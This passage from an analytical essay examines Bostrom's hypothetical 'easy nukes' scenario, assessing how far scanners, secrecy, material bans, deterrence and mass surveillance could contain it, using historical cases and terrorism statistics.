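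False alarms would therefore be a serious problem. Suppose a million bags, parcels and vehicles enter a city every day, and the scanner wrongly flags one in a thousand. Guards would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms a day, or about 18 million in fifty years. In the main case, a city of a million would have about one real attacker in that time. Guards who had seen thousands of false alarms and never a bomb would probably stop looking carefully.

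Even a perfect scanner at the city's gates would miss a bomb built inside the city, where buildings and cars already contain the parts. Scanners could stop people from carrying a bomb into a small place with few entrances, such as a parliament building, but a bomb that exploded across the street would still destroy it.

Detectors would be much more useful in a milder variant considered earlier, in which the bomb requires natural uranium. The bomb would then have a weak radiation signature, and detectors at border posts and factory gates could help catch some of the people who moved uranium illegally. This would make it easier to control the mines.

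### The law on scanning every container

In 2007 the US Congress passed a law that gave foreign ports until July 2012 to start scanning every sea container bound for the United States, using both imaging and radiation equipment, before loading it onto a ship. More than ten million containers were arriving each year, or roughly 30,000 a day.

The government tested scanning every container at a few foreign ports. Equipment broke down, busy ports lacked space for it, and trading partners objected to the cost and delay. The law allowed the secretary of homeland security to postpone the deadline by two years at a time, and successive secretaries did so from 2012 onward, so the requirement never took effect as Congress had written it. Customs officers instead use shipping records to select containers that look risky, and scan a small share of the total overseas. Nearly all containers pass a radiation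 detector after they reach an American port, but by then a bomb would already be in a port city.

Officials gave up on scanning every container when no nuclear terrorist attack had ever happened, and they could reasonably think the money would do more good elsewhere. After the loss of one or two ports, Congress would surely pay for scanners and accept the delays. The law is therefore better evidence that a rich government moves slowly against a threat it considers unlikely than that scanning every container is impossible.

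The more important limitation for easy nukes, which nobody would need to import, is that the law covered only containers from abroad. It did so because fissile material would probably have to come from abroad.

### How many failures cities could tolerate

The main case has 2,500 attempts over fifty years, one for every million people alive in 1950. Even if some defense overcame the difficulties described above and stopped 90 percent of the attempts, 250 sites would still be lost. The table gives the results for several interception rates, assuming each bomb that gets through kills 35,000 people.

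| Interception rate | Explosions in 50 years | Average time between them | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 1 week | 88 million |
| 90% | 250 | 10 weeks | 9 million |
| 99% | 25 | 2 years | 900,000 |
| 99.9% | 2 or 3 | 20 years | 90,000 |

The British interception rate on 28 August 1944, their best single day, was 96 percent. If guards matched that rate for fifty years, about 100 bombs would still explode. For an even chance that no bomb ever exploded, they would need to stop 99.97 percent.

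A single city has somewhat better odds. Greater London had about eight million people in 1950, so on average it would contain eight willing attackers. If each tried once and the defense stopped 90 percent of attempts, the chance of stopping all eight would be 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. If the defense stopped 99 percent of attempts, that chance would rise to about 92 percent.

It is unclear whether 250 explosions would devastate civilization. Nine million deaths would be 0.35 percent of the world's population in 1950, far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent. With five explosions a year, a person in a town or city would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of dying in one each year. That is close to an American's risk of dying in a traffic accident in 1950, and Americans kept driving. But people fear nuclear bombs far more than car crashes, and the risk would be higher than average in the largest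 cities because attackers would prefer them. Still, many people might stay in cities, and economic collapse would be much less certain than at 50 explosions a year, where it seemed likely.

A defense that stopped 90 percent of the bombs would be well worth having, and might even save civilization by Bostrom's definition. But no detector or interceptor comes near that rate against a bomb that doesn't fly, gives off no radiation and looks like household goods. Adding more of the same equipment would not help much, because a second radiation detector would miss the bomb for the same reason as the first. Two checks that each stop 90 percent of the bombs can together stop 99 percent only if they fail for different reasons, so the second check would have to detect something else, such as the behavior of the person building the bomb.

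## Checking whether knowledge and materials could be restricted

Detectors and interceptors act on a bomb that already exists. Governments could act earlier by keeping people from learning how to make the bomb or from getting the materials for it. Either measure reduces the number of people able to build a bomb, and the expected number of explosions falls in proportion.

### Szilard's dilemma

In Bostrom's story, Szilard is at first the only person who knows how to make the bomb, so restricting knowledge is the natural option to consider first. But he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and everyone he tells can then make the bomb too.

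A partial solution may be for Szilard to warn his colleagues that the research leads to a terrible weapon, without saying how, and ask them to trust him. The historical Szilard asked scientists to keep quiet in 1939, before anyone knew whether the danger was real, so his campaign is good evidence of how much scientists will do on trust.

### The secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the campaign from the physicists' letters and later interviews. As early as 1935, Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the form he then had in mind, and they found secrecy alien to science.

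Fission was discovered in December 1938. A chain reaction would be possible only if a splitting uranium atom released neutrons that could split others. On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a nuclear physics group in Paris. He warned that extremely dangerous bombs might be possible and said he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about the same research and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

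Szilard and Fermi had by then made the same discovery in New York. Fermi disliked secrecy, but when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, he agreed to hold back their papers. On 31 March, Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted it would work.

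Joliot refused because he believed in open science and feared that other groups would publish first, leaving his own struggling to pay for its work on nuclear power. A mistaken news report had also led the French to think that the most important facts were already leaking out in America. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart suggests that they would have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. A scientist's reputation can therefore partly substitute for an explanation, but Szilard's was not strong enough.

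On 22 April, the French published their estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research on nuclear energy began in both countries.

The campaign succeeded a year later. In early 1940, Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded others to withhold theirs. That June, two physicists at Berkeley published an important step toward plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then got journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them, and within a few weeks his committee had stopped American journals from publishing any sensitive work on fission. Scientists were much more willing to cooperate because Germany was defeating France.

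This silence may have mattered a great deal. Fermi found that carbon was suitable for use in a reactor and kept the result secret. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon would not work and relied instead on a rare material that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But silence can also reveal secret work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, inferred that there was a secret bomb project, and wrote to Stalin.

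Secrecy helped in 1940 because the real bomb required a series of discoveries and then years of industrial work. Hiding a few of the discoveries could slow a rival who already knew the others, but the easy bomb depends on a single fact. The paper from Berkeley also illustrates Szilard's dilemma, since people who don't know the secret can't tell which of their results would reveal it. Breit's committee had to keep its secrets only until the war ended, whereas the easy bomb would have to stay secret forever.

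### A ban on nuclear physics

Bostrom next supposes that Szilard and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government could not explain the ban in public, so Congress and the courts would have to accept it largely on trust. Universities would have to close their physics departments and force out many teachers and students. Bostrom expects the secret to get out anyway, through guessing, boasting, defiant publication and rediscovery abroad.

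The dismissed physicists would have the training to guess the secret, and they would know from the ban that there was something to find. *Physics Today*'s *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to figure out the technical details of the atomic bomb in the fall of 1945. They had spent the war working on radar, so they had no legal duty to protect the bomb's secrets. If a ban affected 4,000 physicists and each had a one in a thousand chance of working out the easy bomb and revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 98 percent.

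The secret would spread more slowly through boasting. Bostrom imagines people sharing it to impress colleagues, who then tell others to show that they know it too. Suppose ten people start out knowing the method and the number doubles every six months. After five years, about 10,000 people know it. If one person in a million is willing to destroy a city, there is a 1 percent chance that at least one of them would be willing to. It takes more than eight years for a million people to know. Limiting the secret to word of mouth could therefore protect cities for several years, although people who want to destroy a city would presumably try harder than others to learn it.

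Rediscovery abroad could come much sooner. The groups in Paris and New York found the neutrons within weeks of each other, and according to Weart they were the only two groups then doing that kind of experiment. An American ban would not bind physicists in Paris, Moscow or Tokyo. To persuade other governments to impose bans, the United States would have to tell them why, and some of them would then want the bomb. Szilard faced the same dilemma with his colleagues. Bostrom adds that spies would carry the secret abroad and that careless or disgruntled employees would leak it.

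### The unilateralist's curse

Someone who opposed the ban might publish the secret to prove that the ban was useless, or because they believed openness was safer. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyze situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. They show that even if all the members want the common good, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because each member judges separately whether it would do good, and one member who judges too favorably is enough to make it happen.

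Suppose 100 people know how to make the easy bomb, and each has a 2 percent chance of publishing the method. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the chance that somebody publishes is about 87 percent. To bring that below 10 percent, each person's chance of publishing would have to be about one in a thousand or less.

Under the paper's principle of conformity, people should give weight to what the rest of the group thinks before they act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, defends people who act alone and quotes the paper's admission that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. This is a fair objection to a general rule, since dissenters have often been right. The objection is much weaker for easy nukes, because a single mistaken publication could lead to the destruction of many cities and nobody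 could take it back.

The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, and some groups keep secrets far better than it suggests. Roughly 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, at its wartime peak, and the public did not learn what they had achieved until the 1970s. If each of them had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it, someone almost certainly would have. But most of them knew only a small part of the work, and the easy bomb is too simple to divide that way. Outsiders could also rediscover the bomb by doing physics, which was not true of Bletchley's secret.

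### Two tests of secrecy about real bombs

In 1964, the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether secrecy about bomb design would stop another country from building one. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) recounts that the laboratory asked "if a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Three young physicists took part, two at a time. They finished in 1967 after about three person-years of work, according to the National Security Archive (2025). The laboratory then told them that their bomb would have had a yield of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

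The experiment is limited as evidence because nobody built the bomb and the physicists could use the laboratory's computers. James Frank, who edited the summary report, doubted that any three physicists could have designed it, because these were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the field. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the Manhattan Project did not. This advantage limits what Szilard could gain by giving a warning without the method. The laboratory's managers made the team communicate with its overseers only in writing so that facial expressions could not give the team hints, and a ban on nuclear physics would be a much bigger hint.

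The laboratory also estimated that the plants to produce fissile material for such a design would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run. If a young physicist then earned about $13,000 a year, the design cost about $40,000 in salaries, so the plants would cost 1,500 times as much. Secrecy protected the design, which was the cheap part of the work, but in the easy nukes world making the bomb is cheap too.

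The second test took place in court in March 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The judge accepted that the injunction restricted freedom of the press, but he feared that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

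The ban lasted about six months. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts how physicists at another government laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator. The government dropped its case one day after a Madison newspaper published a classified letter in full, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

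In this case, defiant publication happened much as Bostrom imagines it. The government probably made things worse by going to court, since its claim that the article revealed vital secrets suggested that Morland was at least partly right. But no private person is known to have built a hydrogen bomb in the decades since, because a reader of the article would still need fissile material. Losing the same case over the easy bomb would be disastrous, because readers could build it without fissile material.

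*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for deciding when withholding knowledge makes people safer. The paper is mainly about artificial intelligence research, but the framework covers other fields. Publishing does little extra harm if attackers would soon discover the knowledge themselves or lack the skill to use it, and it helps if defenders can use the knowledge to build protection. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because attackers can find them independently and programmers can usually fix them within weeks.

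Under this framework, the case for keeping the easy bomb secret is about as strong as it could be. Publication could not speed up a good defense, because none is available. It would most help people who could use the knowledge but could not have discovered it, which is almost everyone if "any halfwit" can make the bomb. Governments would be right to keep the secret for as long as they could, but they would eventually fail because independent discovery gets easier every year.

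### Why the plans of 1946 relied on uranium

Once the method is public, governments can try to control the materials. American planners, including Oppenheimer, took this approach soon after Hiroshima in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the State Department released in March 1946. They did not expect secrecy about the bomb to last, and they doubted that inspectors could police a world in which every country ran its own nuclear plants. They proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. The Baruch Plan, which was based on the report, added punishments that no great power could veto.

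This reasoning depended on a few facts about uranium. Every known way of making a bomb required it, rich deposits were uncommon, and people used little of it for anything else. An authority that controlled the mines would therefore control every route to the bomb with little disruption to ordinary life. It would also have time to respond if a country seized the plants on its territory, because other countries would notice the seizure and the country would still need many months to make bombs.

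None of this applies to household materials that ordinary life depends on. An attacker would need an afternoon rather than many months, so nobody would have time to respond.

### Removing glass, electricity or metal

If the bomb needs all three materials, governments would only have to remove one, and they could choose whichever is easiest to do without.

Bostrom rules out restricting metal because civilization depends on it almost by definition. Restricting electricity looks more promising, since authorities could seize batteries and magnets, but some people would hide theirs. The world had roughly 70 million motor vehicles in 1950, nearly all with a battery. If police found 99.9 percent of those batteries, 70,000 would remain, or 28 for each of the 2,500 attackers in the main case. It would help the police that stored batteries eventually go dead. But anyone who remembered a school science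 lesson could make a weak battery from two metals and salt water, and Bostrom doesn't say how strong a current the bomb needs.

Even with a ban on batteries, an attacker who built the bomb in a city apartment could plug it into a wall socket, so governments would also have to shut down the power supply. Factories, water pumps and hospitals would then stop or work far less well. World output could easily fall far enough to meet Bostrom's economic threshold for the kind of disaster the ban was meant to prevent.

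Glass would be the least harmful to lose. People could cover windows with shutters or clear plastic, store food in cans and pottery, and wear plastic spectacles. Science and medicine would suffer more. Bostrom objects that even after police had confiscated every pane, broken pieces would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time.

How well a ban on sheet glass would work depends on whether the bomb requires large flat sheets, which Bostrom doesn't specify. His example uses two sheets of glass, and his account of recovery after a collapse also mentions sheet glass. If the bomb does require large sheets, broken pieces are harmless, and police would only have to smash existing windows and watch for glassmaking, which takes a very hot furnace that is harder to hide than a battery. The ban might then greatly reduce the number of bombs. If any shard will do, it would accomplish little.

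Politics would also delay any ban until after the first explosions, and by then many people would have hidden what they needed.

### Laws on explosive precursors

Governments have tried a mild version of this remedy. In 2013, the European Union first restricted public access to some explosives precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also use to make homemade explosives. Lawmakers replaced that regulation with *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) and conceded in its preamble that the earlier restrictions had not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring precursors.

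The new rules have applied since February 2021 and were still in force in 2026. They restrict two more chemicals, including a common fertilizer. EUbusiness reports that member states may license private buyers for some of the restricted chemicals, but only after security screening that includes a criminal background check. Sellers must report suspicious purchases.

In a report on the regulation, the European Commission lists five places where terrorists attacked with homemade explosives: Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and Parsons Green in London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019. All the attacks came after the first restrictions took effect and before the stricter ones did. They show that determined people could get around the first rules, but nobody has a good count of how many others gave up.

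A formal evaluation of the stricter rules was due by 2 February 2026. The European Commission consulted the public in spring 2025, and in June 2026 its website still listed the evaluation as under way. The Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* included questions about how serious the threat from alternative precursors was and how to control them. According to a separate Commission notice, drug makers already get around similar controls by increasingly using "designer precursors", substances that have almost no legitimate use and fall outside existing rules.

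There is some sign that restrictions push attackers toward weaker methods. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, the European Commission notes that terrorists have expanded their methods to include knives and vehicles, as well as drones and 3-D printed weapons. Precursor laws can't be assumed to explain all of the shift to knives and vehicles, which may also be easier to use. Still, a ban on glass would be an enormous success if it led people who wanted to destroy a city to use knives instead.

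The United States has done less. In 1995 a bomb made with ammonium nitrate fertilizer killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to register people who buy and sell ammonium nitrate. The department published draft rules in 2011 but did not finish them. A separate program that required chemical plants to protect dangerous stocks expired in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it. At the start of 2026, the country had no federal licensing system for private buyers of precursors.

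The European experience sets a rough upper limit on how far peacetime governments will restrict ordinary goods. Lawmakers took years to restrict a short list of chemicals that most households can easily do without. A government that had lost cities would go much further, but it would have to restrict things that every household uses.

### Not developing easier methods

The least demanding restriction is to avoid discovering the easy method. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe if it succeeded. He favors what he calls differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because a protective technology could arrive before the weapon it protects against.

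His example is laser enrichment of uranium. Lasers tuned to affect uranium-235 but not the more common isotope make the two easier to separate. He cites R. Scott Kemp, an expert on uranium enrichment who warned in 2012 that the technology could help nuclear weapons spread. A method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would weaken the main barrier to building real bombs, and a small plant would also be easier to hide. In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier without telling inspectors.

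An earlier advance in enrichment supports the warning. The gas centrifuge uses only a few percent of the electricity that the wartime diffusion method used. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, Pakistan used the technology to build bombs, and Khan's network later sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But centrifuges did not enable private individuals to build a bomb, because a useful plant still needs thousands of precise machines. Similarly, laser enrichment would probably increase the number of states that could build a bomb but not bring the world close to easy nukes.

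Bostrom doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could justify the risk. Enrichment accounts for roughly 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so even halving its price would make the electricity only 2 or 3 percent cheaper. Supporters now have a better argument in security of supply. Russia has been a major supplier of enriched uranium, and Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with exceptions until 2028.

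Regulators have not followed Bostrom's advice. In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a company to build a commercial laser enrichment plant in North Carolina, but the company never built it. The company's successor, Global Laser Enrichment, completed an application in 2025 for a plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The commission accepted the application for review that August and planned at the time to decide by early 2027. Governments still keep the details of the process secret, but they do not restrict its development.

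Restraint also requires someone to see the danger in advance. People could recognize that laser enrichment was risky because they already knew what enriched uranium was for. In Bostrom's story, nobody knows that the easy bomb is possible until Szilard thinks of it, and by then it is too late to avoid the discovery.

### How much time restriction buys

Past attempts at secrecy suggest roughly how long restrictions could last. Szilard's first attempt collapsed within weeks, the injunction against *The Progressive* lasted six months, and Breit's censorship and the wartime secrecy that followed protected important facts for about five years. For an easy bomb that any science student could rediscover, a few years is probably optimistic. Governments would have more ways to restrict other versions of the bomb.

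| Version of the bomb | What governments could restrict | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Household materials, an afternoon's work | Only the method | A delay of weeks to a few years |
| The same, but large sheets of glass are essential | The method and sheet glass | Fewer bombs, at a high but bearable cost |
| Five people, a year's work, a small yield | The method and any unusual parts | Probably enough to save most cities |
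| Natural uranium required | Mines and ore | Good protection against individuals, delay for states |
| Real nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium and plutonium | No private group has succeeded so far |

Even a short delay could be valuable. Bostrom points out that a dangerous technology may at first require special equipment and training, so only certain specialists can use it for a few years. Laboratories could screen those specialists closely while governments prepared for wider use. In the main case, each year of delay postpones about 50 explosions and 1.75 million deaths. But the same attackers would remain once the secret got out, so the delay would save lives in the long run only if governments used it to build a way to stop them.

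## Checking whether police and surveillance could stop the users

Even if governments kept the easy bomb secret for a few years, they would eventually have to deal with the people who wanted to use it. They could threaten those people with punishment, or find and stop them before they acted.

### Deterring people who accept death

Bostrom agrees that it makes sense to deter attackers by raising their chance of getting caught. But he thinks deterrence would be inadequate against a sufficiently destructive technology even if the police were certain to catch every attacker, because people in the apocalyptic residual would attack despite the consequences to themselves. An attacker who died in the explosion also couldn't be punished.

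Punishment would work better on people with other motives. An extortionist wants to spend the ransom, so he has to stay alive and out of prison. If a fifth of the 2,500 attackers in the main case were like this (a guess) and certain punishment deterred all of them, 2,000 would remain, or 40 a year. Deterrence alone would have to stop 2,499 of the 2,500 to limit the losses to one city.

Governments might threaten something that attackers value more than their own lives, such as their families. Israel has demolished the family homes of Palestinian attackers partly for this reason. In 2005 a military committee recommended ending the practice, but the government later resumed it, so officials have disagreed about whether it works. The policy also punishes family members who may have done nothing, and it can't deter attackers who have no relatives or don't care about them.

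Rulers are easier to deter because most of them want to survive and stay in power, but deterrence works only if the victim can tell who attacked. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) describes how actors who want to destabilize European countries use proxies to commit terrorist offenses. Some of these proxies do not know whose aims they serve. A surveillance system that could trace every bomb to the people behind it would help deter states from secret attacks, even if it was sometimes too slow to stop a bomb.

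### How reliable the police would have to be

To lose only one city in 2,500 attempts, police and surveillance would have to stop 99.96 percent of them. With today's population of about 8.3 billion, one attacker per million people means 8,300 attempts, and the required rate rises to 99.99 percent.

Real police forces stop a far smaller share of terrorist attacks than this. EU countries reported 45 attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, three failed and 20 were foiled, so the authorities stopped 44 percent. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) gives 19 foiled attacks out of 58 for 2024, or 33 percent. In Europol's figures for 2023 to 2025, the rate depends heavily on the kind of attacker.

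| Type of terrorism | Attacks | Completed | Failed | Foiled | Share foiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist | 62 | 20 | 0 | 42 | 68% |
| Right-wing | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 75% |
| Left-wing and anarchist | 65 | 51 | 13 | 1 | 2% |

The table leaves out separatist attacks because the French figures for 2023 include some from earlier years. Left-wing and anarchist attackers mostly damaged buildings and vehicles, and the police may have put less effort into stopping them. The jihadist attacks are the best comparison with easy nukes, because many of the attackers wanted to kill as many people as they could and the police were looking for them. About a third of these attacks still succeeded, and at that rate about 800 of the 2,500 bombs would explode.

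People who act alone are probably harder to stop. They carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks in 2025, including all nine jihadist ones. Europol does not say how many of the 20 foiled attacks involved lone attackers, so we can't calculate how often police stop them. The rate would be at most 63 percent (20 out of 32), if all the foiled attacks involved lone attackers. It is presumably lower, since groups have to communicate and any member may talk.

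These figures could overstate or understate what police can do. Some of the people behind the foiled plots might have given up anyway, while other would-be attackers may have abandoned their plans early for fear of the police and never appeared in the count. European police also work within ordinary laws and budgets, which would change after the loss of a city. But to go from missing 32 attacks in 100 to missing four in 10,000, the police would have to cut their failures about 800-fold, which hiring more detectives would hardly achieve.

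To try to watch everyone, a government in the 1950s would have had to employ enormous numbers of people. East Germany came closest. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and at least 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million. The same proportion of the world's population in 1950 would have been about 40 million people. Even the Stasi could not watch every kitchen all the time, and someone could make an easy bomb in a kitchen in one afternoon.

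### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches how a modern government might do it in what he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.

If the programs detect something suspicious, they send the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only where there are enough other sensors, such as in most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose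 the Orwellian names to remind readers of everything such a system could do.

He estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to $1.16 trillion, just under 1 percent of today's world GDP of around $120 trillion at market exchange rates. In 2019, when world GDP was about $88 trillion and the population was 7.7 billion, the share would have been about 1.2 percent. GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, is much larger, and by that measure the cost today would be little more than half a percent.

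The world as a whole could therefore afford $140 per person. Bostrom thinks the system might even save money, because nearly eliminating many crimes would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But the poorest countries could not pay for it themselves, since $140 is more than 14 percent of output per person where that output is below $1,000. More than two billion people still do not use the internet, so someone would also have to build the networks to carry their recordings.

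Whether $140 is enough depends on how often the software raises an alarm. Suppose each person is awake for 16 hours a day and the software wrongly flags something once every 1,000 waking hours, or about every two months. It would send out 133 million recordings a day. If an officer can review 200 a day, the system would need about 660,000 officers on duty, which is easily affordable. But people constantly handle phones and many other household objects that contain glass, metal and batteries, so false alarms could be more frequent. At one every ten waking hours, the system would need 66 million officers. Paying them $10,000 a year each would take more than half of the budget.

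Bostrom also suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the reviewing. The system would send each anonymized recording to 100 people chosen at random, and pass it to the authorities if at least ten of them found it suspicious. At the lower alarm rate, every person on Earth would have to watch one or two recordings a day.

A government that gave everyone a tag could not also ban the bomb's ingredients, because the tag needs the same ones: a battery, some metal and probably glass lenses.

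### How many innocent people the system would accuse

Rare crimes are hard to predict because even a very accurate test flags many more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose a government tests 8.3 billion people to find 8,300 plotters. If the test catches every plotter and flags only one in 10,000 innocent people, it still flags 830,000 innocent people, so a flagged person has only about a 1 percent chance of being a plotter.

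Bostrom writes that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if it would prevent another attack. He may be right about public opinion. If each bomb kills 35,000 people, the government saves 350 lives for each innocent person it locks up. The world's prisons already hold roughly 11 million people, so they would also have room for these prisoners.

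But the ratio depends on two numbers that nobody knows, the accuracy of the test and the share of people who are plotters.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocents per plotter, if 1 in 1 million plots | Innocents per plotter, if 1 in 10 million plots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 |

The ratio would get worse over time. The 8,300 plotters are people who would attack at some point over about fifty years, so a single test would miss anyone who became dangerous later. If the government repeated the test every year and wrongly flagged another one in 10,000 people each time, it would accuse about 41 million innocent people in fifty years, or 5,000 for each plotter. It might also have to hold everyone it flagged for life, since it could not tell which of them were harmless.

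No existing test of character is anywhere near this accurate, and too few people have tried to destroy a city for researchers to learn from them. Ideology is also becoming a less reliable clue. Europol describes online communities that glorify violence without any clear ideological aim. The government would have to test children too. Of the 486 people arrested for terrorist offenses in the EU in 2025, at least 130 were 18 or younger, and the youngest was 12.

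Courts currently apply a very different standard. European courts convicted 406 people of terrorist offenses in 2025 and acquitted 99, about one acquittal for every four convictions. Some of those acquitted were guilty of other crimes, and a few verdicts may have been wrong. Still, a prosecutor who brought a hundred innocent people to trial for each guilty one would soon lose the job.

A government could use a test like this in milder ways. It could bar the people it flagged from getting the materials, though that would hardly work when the materials are in every house. It could also make only those people wear tags, as Bostrom suggests in a note. Tags for 830,000 people would cost just $116 million a year, and wearing one is much less harmful than prison. But the police would not be watching the plotters the test missed. If the test found 90 percent of the plotters, 830 would still be free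 to build a bomb.

Watching what people do avoids much of this difficulty. The software would only have to recognize someone assembling the bomb, which should be much easier than guessing what kind of person might build one. If few harmless activities resemble the assembly, officers could clear most false alarms in minutes and nobody would need to go to prison by mistake.

### How much warning the police would get

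According to Bostrom, whether police can prevent an attack depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether police can distinguish them from behavior that nobody wants to ban. He thinks a government that made full use of existing technology could plausibly protect against a considerable share of Type-1 dangers. Easy nukes are among the harder dangers to prevent, because the preparations take little time and look like ordinary household activity.

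Police often catch terrorists while they are still learning what to do. In September 2025, two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a public figure, and police found them through their internet searches for instructions. After a few years in the easy nukes world, everyone would know the method, so nobody would need to search for it.

Simple attacks give much less warning. On 18 May 2025, a man stabbed several people outside a bar in Bielefeld, Germany. He had decided to kill only that month, though he was already a plausible suspect because he had once joined the Islamic State in Syria and still had connections to it. A man who killed a boy in Austria that February had radicalized himself online quickly and without guidance. Europol expects low-level attacks to remain a persistent threat because they need little planning. With easy nukes, an attack that needs as little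 planning as a stabbing could destroy a city center.

If the bomb takes four hours to build and the software recognizes it after two, the police have two hours left. An officer might need five minutes to review the recording and a patrol car fifteen to arrive, so the system would work. If the bomb takes ten minutes and the software recognizes it after five, the attacker will have finished by the time the officer has reviewed the recording. Only an automatic response, such as a device in every room that cuts the power or releases a gas, could be fast enough. Such devices would injure people whenever they went off by mistake.

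Bostrom's sketch has a flaw here. His freedom officers ask the wearer to explain himself, and the police arrest him only if he refuses repeated warnings to stop. That approach suits minor crimes like shoplifting, but a bomb maker would learn from it that he had been noticed and needed to hurry. Once the bomb is finished, he can set it off as soon as the police appear. The police would have to arrive without warning, and they would do this to a great many people who were doing something harmless, such as fixing a lamp.

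An attacker could also cover the tag or take it off. The system would detect this at once, but he would still have a few minutes, and in a city of millions some tags would always be failing by accident. The Panopticon seems able to stop a bomb that takes an afternoon to build, provided its assembly looks distinctive, but it could not reliably stop one that takes minutes. Nobody has tried anything like it, so there is no evidence that a real system could reach 99.96 percent even against the slower bomb.

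### Why one unpoliced country could undo the system

A government that watches its own people perfectly can still lose a city to a bomb from abroad. Bostrom makes this point with a different weapon, a disease that could kill billions after a single malicious release. He argues that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to leave its people unwatched. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is otherwise well governed and refuses surveillance only because its constitution protects privacy.

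A single unpoliced country matters less for easy nukes, since one explosion destroys only one place. But if the aim is to lose only one city worldwide, even a small gap in policing is too large. A country of ten million people would contain about ten attackers. Others could move there, build bombs unwatched, and ship them abroad with timers. If a tenth of the world's 8,300 attackers did this, they could send out 830 bombs.

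Other countries could cut off travel and trade with a country that refused to take part. Guards would have to stop nearly all goods, because detectors cannot recognize the bomb, but closing borders would probably work better against bombs than against a disease, which can spread through a single traveler. A small country, once isolated, would therefore probably not bring down civilization. If India refused, the rest of the world could hardly isolate it, and its population would include about 1,450 attackers.

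Bostrom concludes that some dangers require effective global governance as well as policing. This could be a world institution that compels every state to do its part, or a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency. He writes that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the means would not need to be fully legitimate. He is describing what would work and leaves open whether it would be desirable.

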